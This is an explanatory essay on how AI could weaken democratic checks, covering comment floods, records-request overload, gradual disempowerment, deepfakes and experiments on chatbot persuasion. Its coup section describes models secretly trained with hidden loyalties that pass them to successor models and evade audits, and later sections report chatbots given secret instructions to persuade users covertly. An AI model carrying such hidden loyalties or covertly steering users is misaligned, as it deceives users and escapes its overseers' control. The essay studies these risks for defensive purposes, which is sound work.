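Weakening several checks together is much worse than weakening one. Suppose a president tries to stay in office illegally, and the courts, the press, the voters and the army each have a 90% chance of stopping the attempt. If they act independently, all four fail in 0.01% of attempts. If AI raises the army's chance of failing from 10% to 30%, the president succeeds in 0.03% of attempts. If AI does the same to all four checks, the president succeeds in 0.81% of attempts. That increase of 0.80 percentage points is ten times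 the sum of the increases from weakening each check alone. Real checks are more likely to fail together than this calculation assumes, because they rely on one another. Courts need police to enforce rulings, and voters need reporters to inform them.

### Government as a loop

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, treats government as a loop with three stages, an idea political scientists developed in the 1960s. In the input stage, citizens vote, protest, sue, sign petitions and comment on proposed rules. In the processing stage, legislators, judges and officials weigh this input and decide. In the feedback stage, they announce and explain their decisions, and citizens use the explanations to appeal, complain or vote differently next time. Each stage has to affect the next, so an agency that collects thousands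 of comments and ignores them has broken the loop.

The draft describes seven ways in which AI could break the loop.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Main stage | If every model behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people write and think with a few similar models, so fewer ways of seeing a problem reach public debate. | Input | Current training methods cause it. |
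| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that remember their users and try to please them harden the views those users already hold. | Input | Current training methods cause it, and less flattering models would reduce it. |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written comments, appeals and requests exceed what staff can read. | Processing | It persists. |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content costs far less to make than to check, so corrections arrive late. | Processing | It persists. |
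| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct why an AI-assisted decision went the way it did. | Feedback | Better models would fix part of it. |
| Normative centralisation | Governments that buy a model also get its developer's values. | Processing | It follows from the model working as designed. |
| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less and the owners of AI more. | All three | It persists. |

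The last column concerns alignment, which means making a model do what its developers and users intend. Congestion, flooding and power concentration can occur whether or not a model is aligned. A model that writes only polite, truthful comments can still write a million of them, and officials become unnecessary if a model does their jobs well. Belief homogenisation and reinforcement come partly from alignment. Developers reward answers that people find helpful and inoffensive, which narrows the range of ideas a model offers and encourages it to agree with its user.

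Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that homogenisation affects how people argue, while reinforcement affects what they believe, so the two can occur together even though one makes people more alike and the other entrenches their differences. Two neighbours might defend opposite views in the same borrowed phrases. The theory is coherent, but neither growing agreement nor growing division in a country would count against it. To test it, a researcher would have to measure the variety of arguments and the firmness of opinions separately. In the draft, they also concede that a similar earlier fear, about "filter bubbles" on social media, was overstated.

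Unauditable authority is easier to observe. A lawyer can cross-examine an official under oath to find out whether the stated reason for a decision was the real one. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a model, whose written reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer. Research could narrow that gap, but a system that makes millions of decisions would still be impossible to review in full, and its owner could still cite trade secrets to avoid scrutiny. US agencies are already experimenting with using AI to write regulations. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concerns that this could make their decisions harder to explain and defend. In a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (SEJ, 2026), former federal officials warn that courts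 may overturn such rules. If courts insist on an explanation, opacity hurts the government more than it helps, so this failure requires weak courts as well as opaque models.

### A flood of comments

Of these failures, congested bureaucracy leads most directly from one harm to another. Writing to an agency used to take an evening, so the people who wrote usually cared about the subject, and staff could read what they sent. Suppose an agency proposes a rule on factory smoke and receives one comment each from 1,500 residents and 100 firms and trade associations. Its staff can read 2,000 comments, so they can read all of these.

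Now suppose AI makes writing almost effortless, and everyone sends ten comments. The agency receives 16,000 and reads one in eight. Each sender gets an average of 1.25 comments read, which is hardly better than before, but anyone who still sends only one has a 12.5% chance of having it read. Economists call this a congestion game, in which each person has reason to send more even though doing so makes the channel worse for everyone. A clear, well-argued letter also no longer shows staff that its sender made an effort.

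The agency can't easily sort the genuine comments from the rest. Software that detects AI text is less accurate when the text has been lightly edited, and many real citizens use AI to help them write. A filter strict enough to stop the fake comments would also block some of these citizens. The agency could have its own AI choose what staff read, but any bias in that system would then affect whose comments get read.

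So the agency restricts access, perhaps with a long technical form. Suppose 95% of the firms and 20% of the residents complete it. That leaves 95 firms and 300 residents, which raises the firms' share of comments from 6% to 24%. If the richer half of the residents are three times as likely to finish the form as the poorer half, the poorer half's share of the residents' comments falls from 50% to 25%. If the original flood was deceptive, this is a cascade in which disinformation leads to a rights harm, because residents have less chance to be heard, and then to a shift of influence towards organised interests. The rights harm and the shift of influence can also follow an honest flood.

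These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the kind of hurdle. A long form hardly burdens a trade association, which has staff to fill it in. A quick identity check takes most citizens a few minutes but seriously hinders someone who wants to send 10,000 messages under other people's names. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend quick checks like this, with privacy protections.

Part of this sequence may have happened in California. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, rejected rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. Most board items attract fewer than ten comments, according to Canary Media, but more than 20,000 comments opposed these rules. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by Government Technology, traced them to CiviClick, which sells an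 AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) reports that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and almost none replied. Several people told the agency they had never written or authorised the messages in their names, according to CleanTechnica (2026).

Planning Magazine notes that the board voted 7–5, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. The comments could plausibly have mattered, but nobody has shown that they changed a vote. Most of the 172 people did not reply, but that is also weak evidence of forgery, since people often ignore official emails. If the comments did influence the vote, they helped organised interests directly, before the agency had restricted anything.

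The same tactic should work less well on federal agencies. Marcum and Paine (2026), who have answered public comments as federal officials, explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law focuses on the substance of each distinct argument and doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Very few proposals attract 100,000 comments, but large numbers do influence press coverage, and until recently anyone could fake them without AI. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a form on the government's comment website that asked how many people a comment represented and added the answer to the public total. In a test, they raised one proposal's count from 310 to over a million by the next day. They published the flaw in July, and the agency that runs the site removed the question in September. They don't know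 whether their work prompted the repair, but the repair is an example of an institution adapting within months.

### Maricopa County's records requests

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take their historical precedent from public records requests. Every US state lets citizens request government documents and requires offices to respond. After Donald Trump lost the 2020 presidential election and claimed that fraud had caused his defeat, activists used these laws to search for proof. In Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, election-related requests rose from 100 in 2019 to nearly 1,200 in 2022, according to law professor Rebecca Green's *FOIA-Flooded Elections* (2024).

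Layne (2022) reports in *Pro-Trump activists swamp election officials with sprawling records requests* that an investigations firm asked for records showing who had handled each of a county's 2.1 million ballots. To answer just part of this request, four of the nine staff who dealt with requests spent four days taking 20,000 documents out of boxes, sorting them for scanning and putting them back. In one week of 2022, about 300 identical requests arrived for the digital record of every vote. KEYT's *Election officials confront waves of public records requests from Trump supporters* reported that the county supplied the data, but some of the people who had asked for it couldn't open the file.

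False claims about fraud thus took staff time away from running elections, and no AI was involved. Green emphasises that many of the requesters sincerely believed the claims and thought they were protecting democracy. She describes a "classic vicious cycle" in which overworked staff resign, their less experienced replacements make more mistakes, and the mistakes may create more suspicion.

The precedent, however, supports only the first half of the argument. Maricopa County trained its whole team to answer requests instead of restricting access, and the office received 565 requests from November 2022 to late September 2023, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *After 2020 election, public records requests soared* (2023). That is a much slower pace than Green's figure for 2022, although the two counts may not cover the same requests. Washoe County in Nevada did restrict access, pausing the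 release of documents before elections so that staff could concentrate on the vote, and in 2023 Washington State narrowed the types of election records that the public may see. An open-government advocate called the Washington law an overreaction that would reduce trust. No single place shows the whole sequence, and none of these sources measured whether poorer citizens lost more.

AI has since made public records requests easier to write. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) summarises an investigation into the effects. Ann Arbor, Michigan, received 581 requests in 2021 and 937 in 2025. In July 2026, AI wrote some or all of the text in at least 29% of requests to the US Department of Education, up from almost none before 2025. Some states have responded with laws that make requests easier to deny, a step Maricopa County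 never took.

Much of the increase in public records requests comes from companies looking for sales leads. SmartProcure and Pursuit each send about 180,000 requests a year, and their software turns the records into tips for businesses that sell to governments. The public's right to information can therefore shrink without any disinformation, in which case better fact-checking would not protect it.

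AI may not be the main cause of the delays either. Michele Kimball, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tackling the Root Causes of Delays for Government Information* (2026), blames government systems that cannot manage requests and have fallen behind the public's technology. Adam Marshall's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, from the same institute, calls delays a long-standing problem that has become dire under the second Trump administration. The federal backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, when AI-written requests were only starting to appear. AI and weak government systems can both contribute, because extra requests do the most damage to an office that is already struggling, as Bales's argument about societal capacity would predict.

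### Gradual disempowerment

Overloaded officials may still want to listen to the public. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why institutions have ever listened, and what would happen if that reason disappeared. People influence society deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence it without trying, because economies, states and cultures have always needed human work and thought to function. Each of these systems has therefore had to keep enough people alive, capable and willing to cooperate.

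In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink. The economy could then keep growing while producing less for ordinary people and either more for the owners of AI or more computing equipment.

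States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing wages, a strike that halves wages costs it 40% of its revenue. If most revenue comes from taxes on AI companies and only 10% from wages, the same strike costs it 5%. Governments that don't depend on their citizens' taxes, such as those of "rentier states" that live on oil or similar income, already tend to be less accountable to them. Police and soldiers have also restrained governments, because they can refuse orders and have families among the population.

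The claim about culture is the most speculative. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their communities. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise ideas for one another. Kulveit and colleagues fear that harmful beliefs could then survive without benefiting anyone and change faster than people learn to resist them. Disinformation would be one example. But bad ideas exchanged between AI systems do no political damage until people, or machines with power over people, act on them.

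Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and public opinion can do harm as easily as it can let the state restrain the economy or the public restrain the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent their profits on shaping both laws and attitudes. A company that grows rich by replacing workers with AI can likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that promote further replacement. This feedback loop involves concentrated power and, if the advertising is deceptive, disinformation.

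A policy meant to reduce concentrated wealth can also make rights harms easier to commit. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Poverty falls, but citizens now rely on the government for income even though it no longer depends on them, so it would lose very little by stopping payments to its critics.

This argument's main weakness is that it gives too little credit to deliberate influence, such as voting. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet elected governments are reluctant to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Votes and established institutions can evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. A defender could answer that working taxpayers keep those institutions honest for everyone, and that no country has tested what happens when almost everybody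 is in the pensioners' position. US employment was still rising in 2026, so that test has hardly begun.

### Seizing power without soldiers or officials

Gradual disempowerment can happen without plotters, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what plotters could do with AI. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed many other people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. Staying in power also takes many people. Towards the end of the East German regime, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch 16 million people (Page, *AI and democracy*, 2026). If AI could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a small group could seize and hold power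 without relying on people who might refuse, leak or defect.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to acquire such a workforce. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a loyalty into models that the government and army later adopt, and those models could pass it on to the successors they help build. Or a few people could have sole use of systems so good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons that nobody else could resist them.

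A coup that relied on AI instead of people would require generals and officials to accept their own replacement. They might do so if it happened slowly and for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival country. Gradual disempowerment could therefore make a coup possible even if nobody was planning one when the replacement began. The plotters would also have to trust their machines completely, since no human soldiers would be left to control the machines. This would add to the plotters' risk without making the coup any less dangerous for everyone else.

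Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that include models that refuse to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access for several independent institutions to the most capable systems. The first conflicts with the warning about normative centralisation. A model that refuses a president's order is a safeguard if the order is illegal, but it also means that a private company has overruled an elected government. In early 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to stop using the models of Anthropic, an AI developer, in a dispute over how it could use them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that, whichever side was right, people were making important moral decisions outside the democratic process. Legislatures or representative groups of citizens could instead write the rules that models follow, and outsiders could check that developers have added nothing else. The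 order also showed that a rich country can drop a supplier whose values it dislikes, which would be harder for poorer countries with fewer alternatives.

### What would count against each account

Disinformation has a different role in each account. For Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, it uses up the time of the people who must check it, though truthful text can overload an office just as well. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and states to shape opinion so that people are slower to organise against their loss of influence. If Davidson and colleagues are right, plotters might deceive the public before a coup, but a ruler with an AI army would have less need for anyone to believe the official story afterwards, so a fall in propaganda could be a bad sign.

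The three accounts also differ in how people would lose rights. When institutions are clogged, people lose rights through procedure, and those with the least time and money lose them first. Under gradual disempowerment, governments can ignore or remove rights with fewer consequences each year, perhaps while living standards rise. After a coup, a few people could abolish rights overnight.

The claim that AI-written requests could overwhelm institutions is the easiest to test. It would be wrong if these requests multiplied while offices kept their response times and rules on access, and organised interests gained no advantage. Researchers could also simulate an office receiving such requests before a real one is overwhelmed.

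The theory of gradual disempowerment would be hard to defend if workers' share of income fell steeply while governments remained just as responsive to ordinary voters. A stable share would mean only that the process hadn't started. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking this share, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, and the proportion of popular culture that people still create.

Coups are rare, so several years without an AI-enabled one would prove little. A more useful measure would be the number of people who must agree before a government can use force. The need for broad agreement would have survived military automation in a new form if the law still required many people in separate institutions to agree and if models refused illegal orders in realistic exercises. An audit that found no secret loyalties in the models would be weaker evidence, because Davidson and colleagues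 expect them to be hard to find.

### Cheaper scrutiny, organisation and deliberation

AI also makes it easier to watch the people in power, though all three accounts concentrate on what could go wrong. In 2016, Brazilian activists built a program called Rosie that finds suspicious expense claims by politicians and publishes them. Page expects citizens to use AI in a similar way to compare politicians' statements with the evidence and with their past statements. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions improved their knowledge. The gain was similar to that from an ordinary internet search, so AI's advantage may be that more people bother to check.

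AI can also make it easier for citizens to organise. In some countries, citizens can force a public vote on a law by gathering enough signatures, and AI can help them draft the proposal and find supporters. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman calls such votes "safety valves" but warns that the same tools could produce frequent votes with little real debate. He imagines a European country in 2029 where invented online personas create an impression of mass support for deporting migrants, and the measure passes with 58% of the vote. The scenario illustrates how votes meant to check a government could be used to take rights from a minority.

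Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a more hopeful case in Taiwan. In 2024, after fraudulent advertisements with fabricated videos of public figures spread on social media, the government chose 447 citizens at random and put them in 44 online discussion rooms. An AI system combined their proposals the same day. The citizens favoured making platforms liable for such advertisements over having officials judge content. Parliament passed a law with support from several parties, and within a year advertisements that impersonated people had fallen by 94%. Random selection also makes it difficult to flood the discussions with false participants, because nobody can volunteer.

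The fall followed the law, and a law passed without deliberation might have worked equally well. Audrey Tang, one of the draft's many coauthors, was Taiwan's digital minister when the assembly met. Even so, a government used AI to consult its citizens, acted on the result and reduced one kind of disinformation, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the comment example.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that societies may have only years to adapt to AI, instead of decades. They also share Bales's worry that AI could weaken the institutions that would have to adapt. They are responding to people who expect societies to adjust without much planning, as they did to the printing press and the internet. The repaired comment website and the Taiwanese law show that quick adaptation is possible, but both dealt with narrow, visible problems, and a slow loss of bargaining power would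 be broad and hard to see.

Making scrutiny easier also creates a problem, because asking a question now takes much less work than answering it. The people who flooded Maricopa County with requests believed they were holding officials to account, and an honest citizen with an AI assistant can add to the same backlog. Publishing records before anyone asks for them would help, since one upload can answer a thousand identical requests. An election official in Dane County, Wisconsin, has done this with ballot images.

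## Experiments on persuasion, false claims and biased AI models

The accounts above assume that false claims and biased AI models change what people believe, or at least how hard they resist. Researchers can test these links one at a time with randomised experiments, which assign what people see by chance. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to what they saw. Random assignment rules out the common causes that can confound comparisons between countries. But these experiments usually measure answers to survey questions, not institutional outcomes such as the capture of a court.

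Many of the results are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's answers vary. Someone in the exact middle of a group who moved up by 0.2 SD would pass about 8% of the others.

### The liar's dividend

A politician caught in a scandal can claim that the evidence is fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of dismissing true evidence this way. They were worried about deepfakes, which are realistic videos, images or recordings made with AI. If they are right, disinformation can protect people in power even when nobody believes the fakes, because it makes true evidence less convincing.

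*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments run in 2021 and 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read or watched a report of a real, embarrassing remark by one of four politicians who were no longer active. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement, written by the researchers, calling the story false. One version of the statement cited how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

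Both versions of the false denial worked against written reports. Averaged across the four experiments, appealing to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of the people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable towards the politician.

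The same tactic usually failed against video. Neither version helped in the first experiment. When Schiff and colleagues repeated it in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 SD, but appealing to uncertainty still did nothing. By then, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. An election had also just taken place, which may have made people more partisan. The researchers could not tell which change mattered, or whether the two samples contained different kinds of people.

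A later online experiment found a large benefit for video too. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people, most of them students, genuine footage of an American state legislator slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale.

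That 1.2-point gap is hard to compare with the earlier results because an apology confirms that the politician was drunk. Some of the gap may be damage from the apology rather than a gain from the lie. Only about a sixth of it came through a stronger belief that the video was fake. Showing the same video with an apology, a deepfake claim or no response would separate the two effects.

It is also unclear how much AI adds to the liar's dividend, since politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes existed. In one experiment with written reports, Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim outperformed the apology by 0.10 SD and the plain denial by only 0.06 SD, and the second difference could have been due to chance. Perhaps fear of fakes now makes every kind of denial more believable, but the experiment could not test that.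 The evidence that lying helps politicians is therefore much stronger than the evidence that AI has increased the benefit.

False accusations of disinformation can also hurt the news outlets that report a scandal. In *Populist attitudes and politicians’ disinformation accusations*, a 2022 experiment with 1,330 people, a politician's accusation reduced trust in the accused outlet but hardly affected trust in the politician. Only people with strongly populist attitudes became less trusting of the media in general. Schiff and colleagues likewise found no fall in general media trust when they compared the false claims with silence. A politician may therefore be able to reduce trust in the newspaper investigating them without losing much trust themselves or causing a wider fall in trust that a national survey would detect.

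### Fake scandals and trust in real news

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while fake text did not. Videos made with ordinary editing did as much harm as those made with AI, so AI may matter here mainly because it makes such videos cheaper and easier to produce. Fact checks by journalists reduced the damage.

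Recognising a fake may not undo its effect. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, a 2026 news report on another experiment, says that the videos lowered politicians' ratings even among viewers who realised they were fake. Among American participants, a second viewing lowered the ratings further. But the videos did not change their wider political beliefs. For example, people who watched a fake of Nancy Pelosi did not start supporting the attack on the US Capitol.

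It therefore seems easier for a guilty politician to dismiss a written report than a video, while an attacker seems able to do more damage with a fabricated video than with fabricated text. In both cases voters misjudge a politician, so elections become a weaker check on power.

Awareness of fakes can also reduce trust in genuine news. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In early 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two short quizzes. Those asked to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones answered 28% of the questions correctly, while those asked where real pictures came from answered 88% correctly. The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations and lowered trust in news by about 0.1. Trust fell even in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*,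 which ran the quiz.

Yet the readers who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often over the next three days. Five months later, about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which misinformation makes all news less reliable but harms trusted outlets less than their competitors, so readers need a trusted newspaper more even though they trust it less than before.

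In an extension of the model, trusted outlets can also raise their prices, so misinformation adds to their market power. This concentrates power, but the effect is benign if the surviving newspapers use the money to investigate governments and companies. The result may not apply to people who have no newspaper they trust, since 94% of the quiz-takers already subscribed.

In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. The type of image made little difference to average demand for the outlet's newsletter, partly because many people thought the real photograph was fake. People who believed the image came from AI were about 10 percentage points less interested in the newsletter and less convinced of the outlet's quality, even when the photograph was real. Participants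 were randomly assigned an image but formed their own beliefs about its origin, so some of the 10-point difference may reflect suspicion of the outlet that they already had.

The reaction to disinformation can itself harm rights. In a survey experiment, alarmist warnings about disinformation made people more willing to accept heavy restrictions on speech, while more balanced warnings did not. The effect was small. The alarmist warnings also made people less satisfied with how their democracy was working, but neither kind of warning changed support for democracy in general. A government that wanted to censor its critics might therefore gain slightly more public acceptance of speech restrictions by exaggerating the threat, even if the disinformation had fooled hardly anyone.

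### Chatbots with a political slant

The company or government that controls a widely used chatbot could try to shape opinion through its answers. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested this with 299 American Democrats and Republicans. Each participant used a chatbot with secret instructions to be liberal or conservative, or with no political instructions. All three versions ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

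In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They made a plan, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot gave education 5.0 points more and cut public safety by 6.6.

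In another task, participants asked chatbots about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to end. The slanted chatbots often moved opinions toward their slant, even among people from the opposing party. But on subjects that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved people in a liberal direction. A chatbot can evidently shift opinion even without political instructions from its owner.

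Participants who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. However, Fisher and colleagues measured opinions right after the conversations and required everyone to send at least three messages. People who have just read about an unfamiliar subject might also change their minds again after reading something else.

In a newer study with a longer follow-up, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid almost 3,000 people to discuss social media with a chatbot. Some chatbots had instructions to present social media favourably, and the others gave a balanced account. The favourable chatbots shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD of this remained three weeks later. The effect of a slant can therefore outlast the conversation, at least when people have a reason to discuss the subject.

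### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with unusually persuasive people. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those after a non-political chat.

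| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the subjects, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

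AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at detecting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

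This matters for disinformation because a dishonest persuader can keep making claims after the true arguments run out. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so an AI with plenty of true information would have little to gain from inventing more.

AI also persuaded people to give away money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

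Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. A campaign that reaches voters the night before an election could therefore gain much more than one that reaches them months earlier.

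### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. Velez and colleagues also tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began, to become familiar with it.

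For the next eight weeks, some participants had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could do this only briefly, once per conversation, when the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

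The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 SD, and the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36 SD. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have changed about 1% of the votes and the open conversation about 21%. The 95% confidence interval for the 1% figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the true effect on votes might be zero, or nearly four points.

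The result was weak partly because few conversations gave the assistant a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. After five weeks only a third of them had seen one, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page.

But rarity explains only part of the difference. Among people the assistant reached, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 SD. Participants who tended to discuss subjects that gave the assistant more openings met more than twice as many hidden arguments as others did, but changed their minds no more. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Such short remarks leave little room for the large number of claims that made AI so effective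 against the debaters.

Timing also favoured the open conversation. Participants gave their opinions immediately after that conversation, but many had seen their last hidden argument days or weeks before. Among people who had given the assistant a chance to make a hidden argument within the last 24 hours, the hidden arguments had an effect of 0.099 SD, although these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. If the effect of the open conversation faded as much as the effects in the debating experiments, only about 0.05 SD would remain after ten months. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the initial effect of the hidden arguments was so small, and nobody knows how much of either effect lasted.

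### What this means for an owner who wants to steer opinion

It is hard for a chatbot's owner to influence people strongly without being noticed. A chatbot persuades best with a long, detailed argument, but this also makes its purpose obvious. Raising politics more often would give it more chances to persuade, but would also make it easier to catch. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the public soon noticed.

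Slanting the answers to users' questions would probably work better than dropping hints, because users choose the subject and are already paying attention, as in the experiments on city budgets and social media. Questions about elections are rare, however. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that only about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot, Claude, concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026. In about 0.01%, users asked for a voting recommendation. The best targets may be obscure ballot measures and local offices, because voters know little about them and might look them up shortly before voting.

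Even a very small effect could matter to an owner with enough users. If a chatbot had 50 million users who voted, a true shift of 1 percentage point would change 500,000 votes. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change. In an election between two well-known candidates, the shift would probably be smaller.

Persuasion may work without secrecy. Participants could easily tell that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still changed about a fifth of the hypothetical votes. Noticing persuasion therefore doesn't make people immune to it, but it does let them respond in other ways, such as switching to another chatbot, telling a journalist or complaining to a regulator.

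These responses all depend on someone the owner doesn't control. Participants who used the hidden persuader found it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. They didn't use it less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them for ten conversations a week. A company with many competitors could lose customers this way, though it would lose fewer if it had no serious competitor. A government that also controlled the press could prevent people from hearing about the manipulation. Concentrated power might therefore make AI persuasion more dangerous even if the persuasion became no more effective.

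Outside researchers could look for a hidden slant by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change. This would work well if the slant were the same for everyone. But the assistant in the eight-week experiment argued against each person's views, so an auditor would have to imitate users with different opinions and histories.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that chatbot owners would have power even if every campaign could use the same chatbots, because owners decide which positions their models will argue for. An owner who let only one side of a debate use a persuasive model could favor that side without hiding anything in the conversations. But if owners let everyone use them, cheap persuasive chatbots could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents.

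### How to test two harms together

None of these experiments randomly varied two of the three harms, so none measured an interaction between them. The right method is a factorial experiment, which assigns people to every combination of two or more treatments. Schiff and colleagues used one to vary both whether a scandal was reported in writing or on video and how the politician responded. In their November 2022 experiment, blaming opponents raised support by 0.21 SD after a written report and 0.14 SD after a video. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, 0.07 SD.

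A similar experiment could test concentrated control of AI together with disinformation. Suppose one group uses a chatbot that favours the ruling party, another watches fabricated videos of the opposition, a third gets both and a fourth gets neither. The researchers then ask everyone whether the government may postpone an election. If 10% say yes in the group that got neither, 13% in the chatbot group, 14% in the video group and 22% in the group that got both, the interaction formula gives 22 − 13 − 14 + 10 = 5 percentage points.

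The experiment would have to be large, because the uncertainty in all four percentages affects the answer. With 1,000 people in each group, the 5 points would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take roughly 19,000 people per group, or 76,000 in total, more than twenty times as many as in the eight-week experiment. An interaction as small as the effect of hidden persuasion would be almost impossible to detect in studies of the usual size.

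The liar's dividend would be easier to study first, because researchers could test the original theory directly without making a new deepfake. They could give half the participants the German newspaper's AI quiz and then show everyone a true written story about a politician's scandal. Half of each group would see the politician call the story fake, and the rest would see no response. If the false denial worked better among people who had taken the quiz, awareness of AI fakes would be increasing the dividend.

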